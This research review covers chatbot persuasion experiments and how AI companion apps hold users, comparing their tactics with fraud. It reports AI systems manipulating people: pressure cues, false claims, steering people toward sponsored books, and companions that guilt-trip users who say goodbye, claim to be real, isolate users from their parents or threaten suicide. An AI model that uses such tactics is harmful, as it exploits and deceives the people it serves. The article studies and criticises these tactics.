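A cloned voice persuades people by making the caller seem to be someone they know, but a chatbot that argues in text has to rely on its words. It could pressure people as fraudsters do, by frightening them, making them feel guilty or setting a false deadline, or it could give them facts that seem to support its case. Most of the evidence on which of these works comes from politics, because researchers can try to change thousands of people's political opinions without risking anyone's savings.

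### Eight ways to argue

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

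Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Conversations with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Each model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to give plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, say that other people agree, or borrow techniques from parliamentary debates. Another called for moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own moral values. Another called for deep canvassing, a method campaigners developed for door-to-door visits, which starts with asking about the person's views and listening. The last instruction described all these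 strategies and let the model choose.

The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing may depend on the sense that another person is listening, or it may do worse because a chatbot that spends half of a seven-turn conversation asking questions has fewer turns left to make its case.

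None of the eight instructions was to threaten, shame or hurry anyone. The closest to a fraudster's tactic was to say that other people agree (social proof). The experiments therefore compare facts only with other respectable ways of arguing, and don't show whether facts persuade people more than pressure does.

### What the facts contributed

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model made in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more opinion change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

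The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. A model told to give evidence may also write more, sound more confident and include fewer pleasantries, and any of these could persuade people. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight instructions to compare, the data are compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.99.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Software with web access judged 81% of all the claims to be more accurate than not. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the figure was 78% with any other instruction and 62% when researchers told the model to use facts. The instruction to use facts also lowered the figure for GPT-4.5, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

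The falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large version of Meta's Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they simply told it to use facts. A more likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model asked for dozens of facts about a minor policy runs out of true ones.

### How a reward model picks replies

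Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make open-source models more persuasive by post-training them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The models became more accurate but no more persuasive.

A reward model, a second program that scores replies, did help. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved, so that it learned to predict the change from an unfinished conversation. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, the reward model predicts how persuasive each would be, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score.

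This selection added 2.32 percentage points to the effect of the open-source models. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The open-source models' selected replies contained only about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model was probably also selecting for something else, which nobody has identified.

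Hackenburg and colleagues used their analysis to predict which conditions would be most persuasive. Those conditions moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The models made 22.1 claims per conversation under these conditions, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate.

### What fear and guilt added

To find out what pressure adds, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare a chatbot that uses a lot of pressure with one that uses less. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India each considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements.

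The model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer the riskier fund. For one group, it also had instructions to use manipulative cues. For another, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read one-sided arguments on cards instead of talking to the model.

The researchers tracked eight cues, most of them familiar fraud tactics. The model could appeal to fear or guilt, make false promises, invent urgency or scarcity, press people to conform, or blame an out-group. It could also make people doubt their own perception, or doubt the people and institutions around them. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of replies contained at least one when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal.

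The next table shows the share of participants who responded in each way, calculated from the paper's counts. "Stronger view" covers people who started neutral or on the model's side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the other side.

| Share of participants (%) | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to use cues |
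|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: stronger view | 46.8 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31.5 | 45.7 | 49 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 33.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 |
| Policy: gave up part of a bonus | 12.1 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Finance: stronger view | 16.8 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35.2 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52.1 | 59.9 | 62.3 |
| Health: stronger view | 57.7 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
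| Health: changed sides | 46.3 | 40.7 | 55.1 |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus | 9.7 | 9.9 | 11.0 |

Both versions of the model beat the cards on everything except donations, where the differences could be due to chance. On policy, replies with cues were more than three times as common in one group as in the other, but the results were almost the same. The cues may still have worked about as well as whatever they replaced, since a reply that includes a sentence on guilt has one less sentence for evidence.

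The instruction to use cues did make the model more persuasive in finance and health. Among people who already leaned towards the fund the model favoured, 49.1% moved much further towards it with the cues, compared with 41.7% without them. In health, 55.1% of people switched supplements with the cues, compared with 40.7% without them. Without the cues, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences.

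Pressure may work better when people are thinking about their money or health. But participants also rated how knowledgeable the chatbot was, from 1 to 5. In health, it scored 3.32 with the cues and 2.78 without them. The scores were closer in finance (4.21 and 4.06) and almost equal on policy (4.36 and 4.32), where the cues made little difference. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety rules about medical topics made the health conversations less engaging. The instruction to use cues may have given the model more to say, making it seem better informed. People may also have rated the chatbot as knowledgeable because it had already persuaded them.

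When the researchers looked at individual cues, they found that people changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more when the model blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. A chatbot responds to the person it is talking to, so it may describe one frightening scenario after another to someone who keeps objecting, and none to someone who agrees straight away. Fear would then be most common in conversations that were already going badly, even if each appeal helped a little, so the finding doesn't show that frightening people backfires.

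These correlations are also fragile. The researchers revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made. The software that identified the cues was right on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder set. To measure the effect of fear, a study would have to choose at random which participants the chatbot frightens.

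Pressure tactics also had little opportunity to work in the policy study. In a fraud, a false deadline stops the target from calling the bank. Participants weren't allowed to leave the browser window, so they couldn't have checked anything, and the most they could lose was a bonus of about $3. The phishing experiments described earlier, where people could ignore the message or check it, are better evidence on urgency and authority.

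### People who were paid to persuade

Neither of these projects compared the models with human persuaders. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) paired people taking a quiz with either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, and for each one the persuader had to steer the quiz taker towards either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

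Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. It reduced accuracy at least as much as it improved it, although a score that starts at 70% has more room to fall than to rise.

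Claude had a large practical advantage. It wrote about 70 words on each question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. The rules banned participants from searching the web, and a person arguing from memory for the wrong answer to a trivia question may not have much to say.

Length didn't clearly explain the result. When Liu and colleagues compared several features of the messages together, only Claude's use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" helped to explain its lead, accounting for about 1.5 of the 7.6 points. Sounding certain is an old tactic, and it can't fully explain the lead, because in a second study the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used such words even more than Claude did but was less persuasive. DeepSeek beat the earlier study's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

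Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave about four by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had seen Claude argue for a wrong answer while they were still at least 80% sure of the right one, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Catching a human persuader doing the same made no significant difference.

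People can therefore learn to distrust a persuasive chatbot within minutes if they know enough to notice when it is wrong. They have plenty of chances to do this in a quiz, because most people know some of the answers, but very few on a fake trading platform.

### What knowing the person adds

Personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people worry that an AI system will use what it knows about someone to find the one argument that works on them. The researchers gave some models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments added details such as age, education and party. They also trained models on such information and used it to select replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

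Other experiments appear to show much larger effects. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages ChatGPT wrote to match a reader's psychological profile. Across four studies with 1,788 people, these messages had significantly more influence than messages that didn't match.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the debates that weren't a tie. The odds that its opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human debater.

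Those two figures combine the effect of the personal information with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person. Giving GPT-4 the information increased the odds by 48.7% compared with GPT-4 without it, but the data are compatible with anything from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The paper originally called this difference statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion. The results are therefore compatible with a large benefit from personalisation or none.

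Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality. But people who like new experiences may admire an advertisement written for them and still vote as before. Hackenburg and colleagues used a harder test, measuring opinions before and after.

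The kind of personal information used may matter too. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages to people's demographic details did not make the messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that this result doesn't settle the matter, because the experiment tested only one model and one method. Age and party may be less useful than personality for predicting which argument someone will find convincing.

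The chatbots in the UK experiments could also tailor their answers to each participant's objections without being given any information about that person beforehand. The 0.43 points are the added effect of providing that information. The writer of a single message can't respond to the reader's objections as they come up, so knowing something about the reader in advance should help more than it does in a conversation.

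Personal details can still help fraudsters, who often use them to seem genuine, whereas a political chatbot doesn't need to prove who it is.

### Newer models and a weaker case for facts

The UK experiments ended in May 2025, and all the leading models tested in them have since been replaced by their developers. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction to use facts. Their two experiments, with 19,145 people in total, covered raising the US minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, the instruction did not make the models more persuasive.

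The next table gives the results for November 2025, when each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The figures measure how many more people ended up on the chatbot's side than did in the control group, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, which are measured in points on a scale.

| Increase in people on the chatbot's side (pp) | Basic instruction | Told to use facts |
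|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these differences are small relative to their wide margins of error. The drop for GPT-5 is more convincing because GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT, but the evidence that it harms GPT is stronger.

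They also used a model to rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. People didn't change their opinions more in conversations with more sources, evidence and numbers. Calls to action, such as asking someone to sign a petition, had the strongest positive association with opinion change, and challenging or rebutting the person had the strongest negative one. As with fear, cause and effect may run the other way, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is starting to agree and to argue with someone who isn't.

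The results for evidence have a similar weakness, and a rating out of five may not distinguish ten claims from 25. The choice of issues could also matter. Many Americans have already heard the main facts about the minimum wage, whereas the 707 issues in the UK experiments included many that people rarely discuss, so a new fact was more likely to change someone's mind.

In 2025, Lin and other colleagues tested how much facts matter by forbidding models to use them, and the models became less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. Facts probably help persuade people on some subjects, but the claim that more facts reliably mean more persuasion looks weaker than it did in 2025.

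The chatbots in the August experiment outperformed a human campaign video on immigration, 20.3 points to 13.5. We can learn little from this about who argues better, because the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words and could reply to the person it was persuading.

It is also unclear whether some companies' models are more persuasive than others. Chen and colleagues ranked Claude first and Grok last in both experiments. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025) found no significant differences between older GPT and Claude models, but it included at most five studies of each type.

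### Persuasion by leaving things out

Chatbots can also influence people by holding back information. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on shopping in early 2026. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

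On the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised this only to 26.8%. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. The chat window made little difference, so the effect must have come mainly from what the models wrote.

The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly in almost every conversation, but the best predictors of success were adding warnings and caveats to other books and describing those books in flat, unappealing terms. Fitting the recommendation to the reader was the third-best predictor. The chatbots rarely made things up. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the link between tactics and success may also reflect which customers were easier to persuade.

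The chatbot persuades customers by making a detailed case for one book and writing a dull sentence about another, rather than through pressure or an abundance of facts. Shop assistants have always been able to put customers off a product in the same way, by showing little enthusiasm for it. Customers may never notice the difference, and only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot actively persuaded said they had noticed any bias.

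Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as genuine conviction. But in every group, more than 60% took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Most of them can't have cared much which book they had chosen, and people are easy to steer when they don't care about a choice.

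### Is abundant information a new lever?

Giving people facts is one of the oldest ways to persuade them, but AI changes how much information a persuader can supply and how quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that models could outdo elite human persuaders because they can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. The 614 words that a typical chatbot wrote in Chen and colleagues' first experiment would take a person about 15 minutes to type at 40 words a minute, before looking anything up. A campaigner with a good fact sheet might keep up on one issue, but nobody could do so on any of 707 issues without time to prepare.

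Under the test set out at the start, this could make abundant information new in degree, though not in kind. A person who sent the same facts would be persuading in the same way, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the facts would stop working. To establish even a difference in degree, researchers would have to give human persuaders the model's facts and a way to send them just as quickly, which none of these experiments did. If the humans then did as well as the model, its advantage would lie in supplying information. If they still did worse, something else would have to explain the gap, such as how the model words its replies or chooses which objection to answer.

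A chatbot that persuades people with facts could also weaken their reasoning, even without frightening or hurrying them. Someone who receives a claim every 22 seconds can't check many of them, and in the most persuasive conditions almost three in ten claims were wrong. They may instead conclude that anyone who knows so much is probably right. The chatbot would then be relying on apparent expertise, much as a fraudster posing as a bank official does.

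These results may not carry over to ordinary life. Participants were paid, and many people wouldn't spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot unpaid. Results also differed between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of Akbulut and colleagues' 24 comparisons.

Above all, people give up nothing when they change an opinion on a survey. When Akbulut and colleagues asked people to give up part of a bonus for a cause or a supplement, talking to the model made no clear difference. It did make people more willing to invest a bonus in a fund, but they had a chance of doubling that money.

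Facts are only part of what gets people to pay a fraudster. Still, in many frauds the victim starts asking questions, as the woman with the missing cats did, and answering them well takes a quick and experienced liar. A language model could supply such answers to a scam worker who knows nothing about vets, tax or cryptocurrency, but nobody has tested whether victims who get better answers send more money.

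## Do AI companions hold users with the same tactics as fraudsters?

Romance-baiting scammers use affection to lure people into fake investments, while companion apps sell the affection itself. Both need people to become attached to an invented character, so they probably share some methods.

### How companion apps earn money

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script through each app, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and others annotated the screen recordings. All five sell subscriptions and an in-app currency, which users can spend on extras such as items for their character or better pictures. HiWaifu also plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever a user opens a chat.

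The team counted 276 dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the maker at the user's expense. Many were ordinary ways of selling subscriptions, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X, and did not involve affection.

The industry is still small. Rauh and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report that there were 337 companion apps in 2025, on track to take in $120 million that year. Forecasts vary too much to be useful. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel Companionship*, cite an estimate of about $141 billion by 2030, while *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) cites one of $31.1 billion by 2032.

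Keeping users seems harder than attracting them. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation* reports that Replika has 30.7 million downloads but only about 542,000 monthly users, or fewer than one for every 50 downloads. Longer conversations earn money directly if the app shows advertisements or charges for messages beyond a free limit. On a flat subscription, extra messages add to the maker's computing costs, so they increase profit only if people who chat more are more likely to renew.

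A goodbye matters because it is the last chance to change the user's mind about leaving, and it may also be an emotional moment. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), an earlier study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues first looked at real users of three apps and found that nearly a quarter said goodbye before leaving. People were more likely to do so after a long conversation.

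### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times with each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
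|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0.0% |

The paper's average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellbeing. Including it lowers the average to about 31%. Early press reports, such as Marketing Magazine's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*, gave 43%. None of these averages describes what a typical user sees, because they give every app equal weight however many people use it. The differences between apps are more informative, because they show that some companions nearly always let users leave politely.

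The manipulative replies used six tactics. The next table shows each tactic's share in the audit and the results of an experiment that tested five of them. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the reply | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
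| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", after grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
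| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | Not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

Rauh and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent check, a small test in which they told a character in each of their five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away, and Paradot's was just a picture of the character with a blank expression. One message per app can't establish a rate, but the test shows that such replies were still appearing in late 2025, including in apps that De Freitas and colleagues hadn't tested.

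### Why people stayed

In the experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye and received one of the six replies in the table, chosen at random. They could end the conversation at once with a prominent button or continue for up to ten minutes. They later received a small bonus for the extra time but didn't know about it while chatting.

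All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say worked best by far. The widely reported claim that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement up to 14-fold is based on how many messages people sent after this hint. The increase looks so large because people who got the neutral goodbye sent fewer than 0.25 messages on average. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds to the conversation.

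Some of the effect may come from giving the person something to answer, rather than from emotion. Each of the other replies does this, while "Goodbye and take care" ends the conversation. A fairer comparison would have included a friendly question with no emotional pressure, such as asking what the person was doing that evening. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less determined to leave than someone who needs to sleep.

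After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and pleased they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer after the hint, although in a follow-up experiment it accounted for only six or seven seconds of the extra time. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which fits with people sending short, irritated messages. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. These results are less certain than the effects on time and messages, because the researchers could randomly assign only Jessie's replies, not how people felt about them.

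The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the person had written at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite (42.8%), including someone who answered the restraint message by suggesting a chat "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were not, including one person who told the needy Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

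A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hint works better on people who have talked to Jessie for longer. It worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. Both groups had only just met Jessie, so the experiment didn't test people who have talked to the same companion every night for a year. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that needy farewells work better on people who are more attached, but nobody has tested this.

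Pressure can also drive customers away. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people a short exchange from an invented app and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy reply and 74 after the restraint. After the hint, the tactic that had held people longest, it was only 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye. People still recognised the hint as more manipulative than the goodbye. They were only reading about the app, so their answers are weak evidence of what paying customers would do.

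If the companies had tested their farewells and kept whatever held people longest, the hint should have been common in the audit. It appeared in only 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used any manipulation. The needy reply was more common, although it held people for less time than any other tactic and annoyed them more than most. This mix of tactics would add roughly 15 seconds of chat to the average goodbye. It looks more like melodramatic dialogue than the result of careful tuning, though regular users may respond differently from paid participants who didn't know the companion.

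### Unprompted messages, memory and paid intimacy

Apps can also try to bring back people who have left. Linky sent the researchers dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Game makers have long used this method, which designers call "playing by appointment".

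There is little evidence on how well unprompted messages work. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a study of an AI companion in which users answered 96 of 428 unprompted messages (22.4%) within an hour, compared with 72.6% of the companion's ordinary replies. Timing probably explains most of this gap, since someone who has just received a reply is already holding the phone. The software also discarded around 99% of the about 57,000 possible messages it generated, often because they repeated a recent theme.

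*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes longer relationships, drawing on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. All the participants chose what to share, and a few had posted publicly about their relationships, so the study shows what can happen but not how often.

Several users described memory as a sign of affection. One woman's companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days or weeks earlier, which made her feel "he had genuinely remembered" it. Scam workers collect the same kind of detail for much the same reason. But an app can also sell memory. In Paradot, the researchers received a message that the character was forming memories, and when they clicked to see the memories, they found an offer to upgrade.

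Flattery works in a similar way. When one participant said she gave up easily, her companion called this "a very smart thing to do", and she began to trust its judgement more and ask for it more often. Excessive agreement is also common in chatbots that aren't sold as companions, so it may come from training rather than a plan to keep customers.

Some users pay to repair their relationship with a companion. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would block her during arguments, and that she had to buy extra messages because winning him back quickly used up her free ones. Linky, Paradot and Replika give the relationship a level that rises with use and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion says something positive when the user buys it a present.

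General-purpose chatbots can encourage attachment too. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was "user retention", which it defines as trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. The models did this in 77% of the relevant conversations on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

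Despite the category's name, the test didn't measure whether models discourage people from leaving or whether anyone stayed longer. The prompts were also meant to draw the behaviour out, so the 77% figure doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary conversations, and companies have since replaced all the models. The most useful result may be that Claude 3 Opus scored 84%, twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shows that models from the same company can differ widely in this behaviour.

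*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a newer test, defines engagement hooks more broadly, to include cliffhangers, unfinished topics, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, and phrases such as "I'm always here for you", but only when they go beyond what the user asked for. That condition makes sense for a chatbot that helps with tax returns, but it is much harder to apply to a companion because the user did ask for company.

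### How companion techniques compare with fraud tactics

| Companion technique | Similar fraud tactic | Lever | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint that the user will miss something | An offer that expires tonight (scarcity) | Curiosity in the app, haste and fear of loss in the fraud | Loose |
| Neediness | A lover's sudden emergency | Guilt and the wish to help | Close, but guilt had no measured effect in short chats |
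| Flattery and constant agreement | A scammer's compliments | Liking | Close |
| Remembering personal details | Using details from the target's file | Trust | Close, though a caller from the "bank" uses details to prove an identity |
| Daily rewards and relationship levels | A small payout followed by larger deposits | Reciprocity and commitment | Partial |
| Suggesting that family won't understand | "Don't tell anyone about this" | The absence of anyone who might object | Partial |
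| Rankings of popular characters | Fake reviews and accomplices | Social proof | Weak |
| Very little | A false bank official or policeman | Authority | Mostly absent |

Missing out is only a loose match for scarcity. Jessie hinted at a piece of information but held it back, as a television serial does when it ends on a cliffhanger, and the people who wrote back wanted to know what it was. The hint came with no deadline or threat of loss. Using curiosity to influence people is an old tactic, but neither Cialdini nor Stajano and Wilson listed it separately.

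The evidence on guilt varies with how long people have known the companion. Guilt had no measurable effect on people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes. But *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, quotes a person whose companion often said things like "Don't abandon me". This person sometimes pressed a button to generate a different reply and felt bad afterwards, "because it feels like I've just erased or ignored what she said". Romance scammers also wait until the target cares about them before inventing an emergency.

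A fraudster isolates a victim because a relative might expose the lie. An AI companion has less to hide, but family and friends compete with it for the user's time. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said that they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised to stay by her side. Hiniker and colleagues also found a companion chatbot that went further, complaining that parents "always get in the way and ruin the fun!" and suggesting that the user run away with it. They don't report how common such replies were.

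Authority would be out of place in most romances. The nearest equivalent is a chatbot that claims to be a therapist, which *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists as a misleading design. Jessie's "No, you're not going" was an order, but it had nothing behind it, whereas a fraudster posing as a policeman can threaten arrest. About a third of the people who replied to that message reacted with discomfort or hostility.

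Social proof appears in the apps' shops rather than in their conversations. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot display how many people use each character and how highly they rate it, but the researchers who examined these apps couldn't agree on whether this was manipulative. Social proof would probably backfire in a romantic conversation, because a companion who mentioned thousands of other admirers would spoil the user's feeling of being chosen.

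Most of the techniques in the table are older than generative AI, and several came from ordinary software rather than from fraud. Hiniker and colleagues cite pop-ups that make people feel bad for declining an offer and on-screen characters that urge people to do something. Users also recognised the farewell tactics from human relationships. When participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment discussed it on Reddit, one compared Jessie's reply to that of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. A human could use the same words to the same effect, so by the test set out at the start, the farewells are new only in delivery.

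### How companions differ from fraud

A fraudster may take everything a victim has and gives nothing of value in return, while a companion's maker wants the user's time and a modest, repeated payment in exchange for conversations. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, found that talking to his companion about family problems helped his mental health, and thought "the $40 is worth it". The AI-related romance and family-emergency frauds reported to the FBI cost victims an average of about $30,400. Small payments to a companion app can add up, and a user may regret the hours more than the money, but they can usually stop without losing their savings.

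Users also know that a companion app's characters are AI, since the app advertises this, whereas a romance scam fails if the target learns who is typing. Joshi and colleagues argue that dark patterns can still work on people who know they are talking to an AI, because the patterns use habits such as returning a kindness. The experiment with Jessie supports this argument, since many participants were polite to the AI even though they knew what it was.

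However, a character can contradict the label on the app. One participant's companion told her that its existence "was simply the truth". Another companion recommended a restaurant near where a user was travelling, and later claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew this was made up but felt less lonely anyway. Linky also mixes messages from AI characters with messages from human users without clearly separating them. A user who mistakes one for the other is in much the same position as the target of a scam.

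Companies have also used false affection to sell things without AI. Chen and Hiniker recount that Match Group itself sent users of its dating services misleading notices that someone was interested in them, to sell subscriptions. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in 2019, and the company is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising.

Intent is harder to prove when a language model writes the messages. In Tech Policy Press' *When Users Say Goodbye to AI*, De Freitas said of a companion, "It doesn't want you to leave." This vividly describes the replies but doesn't establish that anyone designed them to hold people. In the most disturbing case in Chen and Hiniker's study, a Character.AI character told a woman that he would kill himself if she left. Another user had based him on a character in a book who had a mental illness, and may only have wanted him to resemble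 that character.

The audit has the same problem. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose characters at random from the popular ones, and some may have been possessive because users like them that way. Linky has a category for obsessive, jealous lovers. The high rates for PolyBuzz and Talkie could therefore reflect which characters are popular, as well as how the companies built the software.

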